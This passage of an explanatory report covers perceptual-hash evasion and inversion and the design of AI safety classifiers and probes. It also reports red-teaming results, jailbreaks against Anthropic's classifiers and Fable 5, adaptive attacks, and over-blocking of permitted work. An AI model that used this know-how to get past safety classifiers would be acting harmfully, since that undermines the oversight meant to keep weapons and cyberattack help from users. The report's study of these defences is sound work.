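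In the same study, CertPHash recognised ordinary edits better on average than PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. But a service that adopted it would need a new list of hashes, which only organisations with the original pictures could compute. *RD-PHash*, a proposed defence for hashes like PDQ, outperformed CertPHash in its developers' tests but does not yet have a formal guarantee.

### Recovering pictures from hashes

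These defences all concern matching, and none stops a hash from revealing what the picture shows. Microsoft originally said that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. Struppek and colleagues found that even NeuralHash's 96 bits contain some information about the subject. A classifier given only the hash picked the right one of 85 categories 8.8% of the time, against 1.2% for guessing. That is a weak signal for one picture, but the hashes of a person's whole photo library could together reveal something about it.

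In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct pictures from their perceptual hashes. They trained an image-generating network on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes, using a graphics card released in 2015. Given hashes of other portraits, the network produced faces that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. The attack worked to some degree on PDQ, NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and a simpler function called aHash.

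The reconstructed pictures are more impressive than their similarity scores. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes agreed with the originals on 54.8% of PDQ bits, and those from PhotoDNA hashes on 61.3%. Two unrelated pictures already agree on about half their PDQ bits, so 54.8% is only slightly better than chance, although Hawkes and colleagues argue that even a score of 50% means half the image's features are correct. The study also used only portraits, and a network trained on portraits will produce a plausible face whatever the hash. The results show that hashes leak recognisable details, but not that somebody could recover an arbitrary photograph.

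Even a partial leak matters for Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people with sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash of the image and sends only the hash, which participating platforms can use to block the image. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023. On the service's website, NCMEC assured users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice that year to dispute this and had received no reply when they published.

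They advise people to report only pictures that are already online or likely to appear there soon. That seems too cautious for a teenager facing blackmail, for whom the threat of publication is more immediate than the risk that someone will steal a hash and reconstruct part of the picture. They also propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would show platforms only the hashes that match pictures they already store. They knew of no existing protocol suited to this kind of service, which has to check a few reported hashes against billions of stored images.

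Inversion also complicates the choice of hash length. A longer hash can separate more pictures and so produce fewer collisions, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that it also carries more information about the picture. PhotoDNA has the longest hash of the four and gave arguably the best reconstructions. Length isn't the only factor, because aHash's reconstructions also looked closer to the originals than PDQ's, even though aHash has only 64 bits.

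### Keeping the algorithm secret

Microsoft and NCMEC give PhotoDNA only to organisations that sign a non-disclosure agreement. DualShield's tests suggest that secrecy can help, since attackers evaded the unprotected hashes in 98.6% of attempts when they knew the function and 20.6% when they didn't. But a function that many companies use is hard to keep secret, and a working copy of PhotoDNA leaked in 2021. Microsoft can't replace the function unless someone recomputes the hash lists.

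An attacker may not need all the details of a secret perceptual hash, because attacks developed on a public one could also work against it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, warns that an alteration which fools one perceptual hash is likely to fool many others. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton-Ferrer, 2020) raises the same concern about forced collisions.

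Keeping a hash function's code secret also keeps out people who would report its weaknesses. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, say researchers had done little testing of these functions against attackers partly because the source code wasn't public. PDQ's code is public, yet PDQ resisted forced collisions better than PhotoDNA did.

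It makes more sense to protect the hash lists and the results of individual scans than the hash function. An attacker without a list has fewer targets for forced collisions and no hashes to invert, and one who can't see scan results has trouble checking whether an evasion worked. Prokos and colleagues note that providers already guard both closely. A service can keep doing so after its hash function becomes public, as long as it scans on its own servers.

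## Learned classifiers: training, operation and cost

Companies rely on learned classifiers to catch harmful requests that aren't on any list. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are among the best documented, block attempts to get Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to training examples

Training a classifier starts with writing down what is forbidden. Traditionally, engineers then collect thousands of examples, and people label each one safe or unsafe according to the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier trained this way never processes the rules directly and has to infer them from the labels. Gathering enough labelled examples can be slow and expensive.

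In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write most of the training examples. Their rules, which they call a constitution, list forbidden kinds of content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the permitted kinds, the classifier would block too many harmless questions on related subjects.

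A model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes prompts for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate these examples, reword them or rewrite them as known types of jailbreak, and another model invents new attacks. The engineers also add a large pool of harmless conversations to keep false positives down. They collected these conversations from contractors, not from Claude's users.

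Google DeepMind relied more on real material for a filter against cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used ordinary user traffic with personal details removed, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and security experts chose and labelled the short attack requests. The experts also supplied harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. These questions make good training examples because a classifier is especially likely to get them wrong.

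### Training and the threshold

Engineers usually start from an existing language model and fine-tune it on the labelled examples. Each example has a label *y*, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and the classifier estimates a probability *p* that it is harmful. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A harmful example with a *p* of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a *p* of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers caught more jailbreaks when they were larger or trained on more data.

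The operator then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks an input or output. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

Kramár and colleagues instead gave each error rate a weight and minimised the weighted average. They weighted the rate of wrong flags on ordinary traffic at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5, and the rate of wrong flags on harmless security questions at 2. Weighting wrong flags on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks makes sense because attacks are so rare.

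### Prompt, answer or whole exchange

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers screened prompts and outputs separately. A prompt classifier acts earlier, but it has to predict whether the output would be harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested both on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack an earlier version of the classifiers. Claude's own safety training let through about 14% of them. Adding a prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and also adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

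Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can miss an attack if neither text looks harmful on its own, for instance because the answer uses a code that only the prompt explains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks of this kind and replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer together with the prompt.

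To compare the two designs, researchers paid red-teamers to attack each one and report what worked. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the separate classifiers in 695,000 attempts, and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000.

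The exchange classifier's rate was less than half as high, but it is based on only two successes. If every attempt had the same chance of success against either design, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more computing because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

BloomScrub, which rewrites copied text, has to wait for a complete answer. A chatbot that shows its text as it writes needs a faster check, so Anthropic's classifiers score the answer repeatedly while Claude is producing it. The 2025 output classifier estimated after each token how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed the threshold.

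The software that acts on the classifier's score also has to work. One apparent success against the 2025 system depended on a bug that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer.

Training a classifier to score unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The paragraph appears in the training data once as harmful and once as harmless, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5. A filter trained this way would score many harmless openings too high.

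### The 2025 version

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a very strict prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none reported getting answers to all ten target questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use.

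An improved version was much more practical. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the people in the original trial had not attacked this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many questions, against the first generation of classifiers.

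### The 2026 version: a probe for everything

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, published in January 2026, makes most of its decisions without running a second model. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

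*z*ₜ = *W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *ψ*ₜ contains the activations at token *t* from all the layers, *W* contains the weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the score *z*ₜ into a probability. Training the probe sets only *W* and *b* and leaves Claude unchanged.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate guard would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

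The score varies erratically from token to token, so training uses the average *z̄*ₜ over the latest 16 tokens, and the deployed probe keeps a running average. A single odd word is therefore unlikely to stop an answer, but a harmful passage will usually raise the score for many tokens in a row.

The training also deals with the problem of harmless openings, by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If ℓₜ is the cross-entropy loss at token *t*, the loss for an exchange is

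L = Σ *w*ₜ ℓₜ, with *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ)

A token with an average score of 4 counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe is therefore barely penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. A single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised. This weighting suits a filter that stops the answer at the first flag.

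On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. A separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, let through slightly fewer and flagged fewer harmless scientific questions.

### The 2026 version: a stronger check for a few

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

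*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part, apparently because the two parts make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. The probe can also have a fairly low threshold, because its false alarms lead to another check rather than directly to a refusal.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues measured the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning it ran alongside the live service without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in live use. An unknown share of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals.

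| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the 2025 design. Some of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut the cost of the larger classifier to about a third even without a cascade. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

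Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it reduces computation. The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one success in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to rank it reliably above the intermediate systems.

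### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them found one attack that obtained answers to all eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The result doesn't cover questions on other subjects.

The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and yielded answers to six or seven of the eight questions. It arguably qualifies as a universal jailbreak under Cunningham and colleagues' general definition, which requires success on only a majority of questions.

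Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours also doesn't prove that none exist. No one found any in the table's third system, the cascade without a probe, during its own bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found some using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Later in 2026

Anthropic has since extended the design to hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. Again, the two together determine whether traffic is blocked. Anthropic gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

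These newer classifiers fire much more often than the 0.05% suggests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the newer one covers more subjects and a session can contain many requests. But Anthropic also made the classifiers stricter on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer.

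At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost every question about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of this reduction came from changing the rules to let users search source code for vulnerabilities. A false positive rate depends on what the rules forbid, so it can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate.

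Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one with help from a second, weaker model. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information on two of 200 forbidden or borderline questions.

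### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that screen only the prompt, using activations from one middle layer. The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful request can go undetected in a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Their preferred design calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest.

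The researchers compared this probe with Gemini models that had instructions to classify the same prompts. The table gives the results for short prompts.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |

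The probe missed the same share of attacks as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic. All three filters made many more mistakes than one might expect from Anthropic's figures, but the tests differ, and harmless security work closely resembles hacking.

Kramár and colleagues also built a two-threshold cascade. It uses the probe's result if the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Some of these combinations outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

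### Models that read the policy

A company can also give a language model the written policy along with each item and ask whether the item breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download, works this way and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A games forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and start using it without collecting any examples.

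OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each item, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, scored 52.2%. Under this scoring rule, a model's accuracy on any single policy can be higher than its overall score.

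OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads a written policy. Similarly, in results from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than a larger Claude model given only instructions, refused fewer harmless requests, and cost less to run. A policy-reading model is more attractive when the rules are new or change often.

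OpenAI's Safety Reasoner requires a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of all computing for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers find the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Sometimes it reviews an answer while the user is already receiving it. This avoids a delay, but a harmful passage may appear before the system intervenes.

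Anthropic cuts the cost by having the model that held a conversation also assess it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking for a safety assessment. Claude has already processed the conversation, so this requires only a few more tokens. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the response, it is better suited to finding misuse for human review than to blocking an answer.

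### Compared with a lookup

| | Lookup | Probe | Separate trained classifier | Policy-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Very little | Very little | Another model run | Another model run, plus written reasoning |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Almost none | Small if it scores text as it appears | Longest, unless it runs in the background |
| Time to change a rule | Until the next lookup | Retraining | Retraining, often for weeks | As long as it takes to edit the policy |
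| Explanation of a flag | The matching entry | A score | A score | Written reasoning |

Probes have removed much of the cost advantage of lookups, but only for companies that can access the main model's activations. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally can't add a probe. Probes are also trained on a specific model's activations, so a new model will generally need a new probe, while a hash list works with any model.

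Lookups are still much faster to update than classifiers. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic needed about two weeks to train and release a classifier that blocked it. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Editing a policy is quicker than retraining, but someone has to test how the model applies the new wording.

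Anyone with access to a classifier's constitution can check what the classifier is supposed to block, but not why it blocked a particular message. A policy-reading model gives reasons, but OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content, even rules that are not in the policy. A reviewer handling an appeal would therefore have to check the reasoning against the policy.

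## Where learned classifiers fail

A classifier can flag items that are not on any list, but its accuracy on them depends on how closely they resemble its training examples.

### Distribution shift

Engineers usually test a classifier on examples set aside from its training data. The error rates they measure will hold in use only if real inputs resemble that data. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift.

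A shift can lower recall even though the classifier itself stays the same. Suppose harmful prompts come in several kinds. If kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of them and the classifier catches a share *Rᵢ* of that kind, its overall recall is

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ

A classifier that catches 95% of familiar attacks and 30% of unfamiliar ones would have a recall of 88.5% on a test set where one attack in ten is unfamiliar. Its recall would fall to 43% if four in five attacks were unfamiliar after release. Attackers partly control the share of unfamiliar attacks, because they drop phrasings that fail and reuse those that work.

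### Public benchmarks and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

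Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The study's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that flagged nothing would therefore score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The recall figures in this table are calculated from Young's totals. Those for new prompts are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless ones.

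| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than half. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy is because the new set has few harmless prompts.

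Young reports that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised best of the models tested, but it was also one of the least usable because many of its outputs contained no readable verdict. The study counted these outputs as errors, although a cautious operator could treat them as flags. The model answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Lookups and probes can't fail this way because they don't generate text.

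Even Qwen3Guard's result calls for some caution. The new set is small, and its prompts use styles of attack that were expected to succeed. Some prompts are barely harmful, such as a published example in which someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's vendor database. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but a guard model's developers might reasonably have defined "harmful" differently.

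### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured distribution shift on a larger scale, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Just under half were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions that try to take over an AI system, often from inside an email or document it is processing. The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four open models.

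In the usual test, a probe trains on part of every dataset and then classifies the rest. In Fomin's stricter test, it trains on all the datasets except one and then classifies that one, and this is repeated for each dataset.

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, which means the share of pairs it put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across all four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

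Results on individual datasets varied widely around the average. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections aimed at AI agents, without training on any of them. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of these attacks. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

False alarms also rose. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a sample of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company that installed such a filter might see a similar jump because its staff write differently from the people in the training data.

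Fomin also tested several existing filters. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. An injection detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. A language model instructed to spot injections caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections, depending on how the instructions were worded. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

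Seven standard remedies for distribution shift, including reweighting the training examples, barely improved the probes. The best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points.

### How far a classifier resembles a loose lookup

Fomin's results suggest that these drops have a slightly different cause from memorisation of individual prompts. A probe that had memorised known prompts and recognised only close copies should do badly on unseen prompts from familiar datasets, but the Llama probe's AUC on those was 0.997.

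The probe had probably learned, in part, the style of each dataset. A separate classifier using the same activations correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so for those, recognising the dataset is enough to classify a prompt correctly.

Style can't be the whole explanation either, because the probe did much better than guessing on a completely new dataset. A lookup, even one that listed styles instead of prompts, would have nothing to match there and could only guess. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most influential features in a related classifier depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

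The evidence is weaker for Qwen3Guard. Young suspects that its training data contained some of the public prompts, but could not confirm this. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style and difficulty, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen3Guard memorized the public prompts or handles harder cases poorly. It still flagged about a third of the new harmful prompts and roughly 9% of the harmless ones, so it does more than match known prompts.

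Classifiers of this kind seem to learn families of prompts. They perform well on new prompts from families they were trained on, but unpredictably on new families. An exact lookup has no recall on unlisted items, and operators know this from the start. A classifier usually has some recall on such items, but for a new kind of harm, nobody knows how much until someone has collected examples and tested the classifier on them.

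### Trigger words

Classifiers also pick up on words that are common in attacks. If the word "ignore" appears far more often in malicious training prompts than in harmless ones, training will tend to raise the score of any prompt that contains it, including a question about how to ignore a noisy neighbour.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of how often prompt-injection detectors raise false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. The paper compared word frequencies in injection attacks and ordinary text to find these trigger words. Language models then wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of them, with 113 prompts for each number of trigger words.

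*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how several general-purpose guard models did on the test. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and the rate for WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. The counts are small (3.5% is only four prompts), but all three models had more false alarms when there were more trigger words. A slightly higher threshold would not have prevented all of them, since WildGuard's only false alarm on prompts with two trigger words came with 99% confidence.

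LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 harmless prompts. A filter that never flags anything would get the same score, so this result means little by itself. In Young's tests, the two versions of ShieldGemma caught only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts.

Reliance on suspicious words can also cause misses when a harmful request doesn't contain any. In Young's tests, the guard models on average allowed 87% of the 28 harmful requests written in ordinary corporate language. They allowed 8% to 24% of the blunter requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, depending on the category. Engineers can reduce both kinds of error with training examples that teach a classifier not to base its verdict on particular words, such as the harmless security questions in the training data for Google's probe.

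### A photograph for the doctor

Some false alarms happen because the filter lacks information that training cannot supply. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco who photographed his young son's infected genitals in February 2021 because a medical professional had asked for pictures. His Android phone backed up the photos to Google's servers, where the company's software flagged them as child abuse.

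Google reported Mark to the authorities without telling him, and its employees went through his whole collection of family photos, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Much the same happened to a father in Houston. Police investigated both men and concluded that neither had committed a crime, but Google permanently closed their accounts, Gizmodo reported. Mark had relied on Google for his email, photo storage and phone service. Both men had contested Google's decision without success when the Times published its article, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

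The pictures showed a child's genitals, and they were new, so no hash list could have contained them. They were innocent because a doctor had requested them, but nothing in the pictures showed that. A more accurate classifier might have made the same mistake, because an abusive photograph can look identical to one taken for a doctor.

Human review did not help the two fathers, because Google's employees agreed with the software's classification. A reviewer who sees only the flagged picture has the same information as the classifier. To judge the picture more accurately, the reviewer needs to hear from the person who took it.

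Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Two known mistakes don't give an error rate, because such cases become public only if the person affected is willing to tell a reporter they were accused of child abuse. Two months after the Times article, *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) described Google's goal as preventing abuse while minimising the risk of incorrect suspensions.

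### Complaints about over-blocking

False positives from the safeguards on recent language models do less damage but affect many more people. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one security researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" triggered them. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) also quotes Suiche, who works at the AI security company Tolmo. He was more sympathetic and thought it better to start strict and relax the rules later.

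Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model's refusal to discuss biology became a running joke and that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

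Anthropic has published a list of what it wants its classifiers to do. In cybersecurity, it wants them to block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It does not want them to block benign work, such as debugging or installing patches. A middle category, "low-risk dual use", includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through, but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them.

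By these definitions, blocking a programmer who is debugging is a false positive, but blocking a penetration tester on a lawful job is not. Both users may well complain, so a company can count far fewer false positives than its customers do without either being wrong about the facts.

Anthropic's published figures don't show how common false alarms are. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but that figure includes requests they were right to block. Anthropic didn't give the starting points for the later cuts of about 85% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity. According to its system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic also still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers benefit much less from the biology cut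 than people asking about their lab results do.

### Deliberate evasion

An attacker who knows that a filter exists can keep changing a request until it gets through. An adaptive attack is one designed or revised to beat a particular defence. As Fomin notes, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks in 2025 to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The prompts in a held-out dataset don't change in response to the classifier, so a classifier that does well on them may still be easy to evade.

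High recall offers limited protection against persistence. If each attempt has a chance *q* of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A classifier with 99% recall misses 1% of harmful prompts, so 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not. Attackers can learn from each refusal, which helps them, but variants of one bad idea tend to fail together. The operator may also notice the refusals and close the account. Red-teaming results, such as the one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers, are therefore more informative about determined attackers than recall on a fixed set of prompts.

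Fable 5 shows how hard it is to judge what a successful evasion means. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users bypassed its restrictions within days of its release. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Their report and a similar claim by another researcher alarmed the Trump administration, CyberScoop reported, and on 12 June the administration put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

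Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On that evidence, the evasion gave an attacker very little. The company has since proposed grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, even if it evades the classifier every time.

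This kind of grading makes sense for a classifier that blocks a wide margin of probably harmless requests, because many evasions only let through requests in that margin. It would make less sense for a list of abuse images, where every successful evasion lets through an image that people have confirmed is illegal. Anthropic also says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

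Attackers can also cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes tests in which small changes to harmless pictures made image guard models classify them as unsafe. Each colour value changed by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. With an attack method from earlier research, Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly flagged 54% to 62% of the altered pictures when they were paired with general questions, such as what the image depicts. It flagged none of the unaltered pictures, but only because the researchers had replaced any question that caused a false alarm on them.

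Unlike a forced collision against a perceptual hash, this kind of attack doesn't even require the hash of a forbidden picture.

### Finding, explaining and appealing errors

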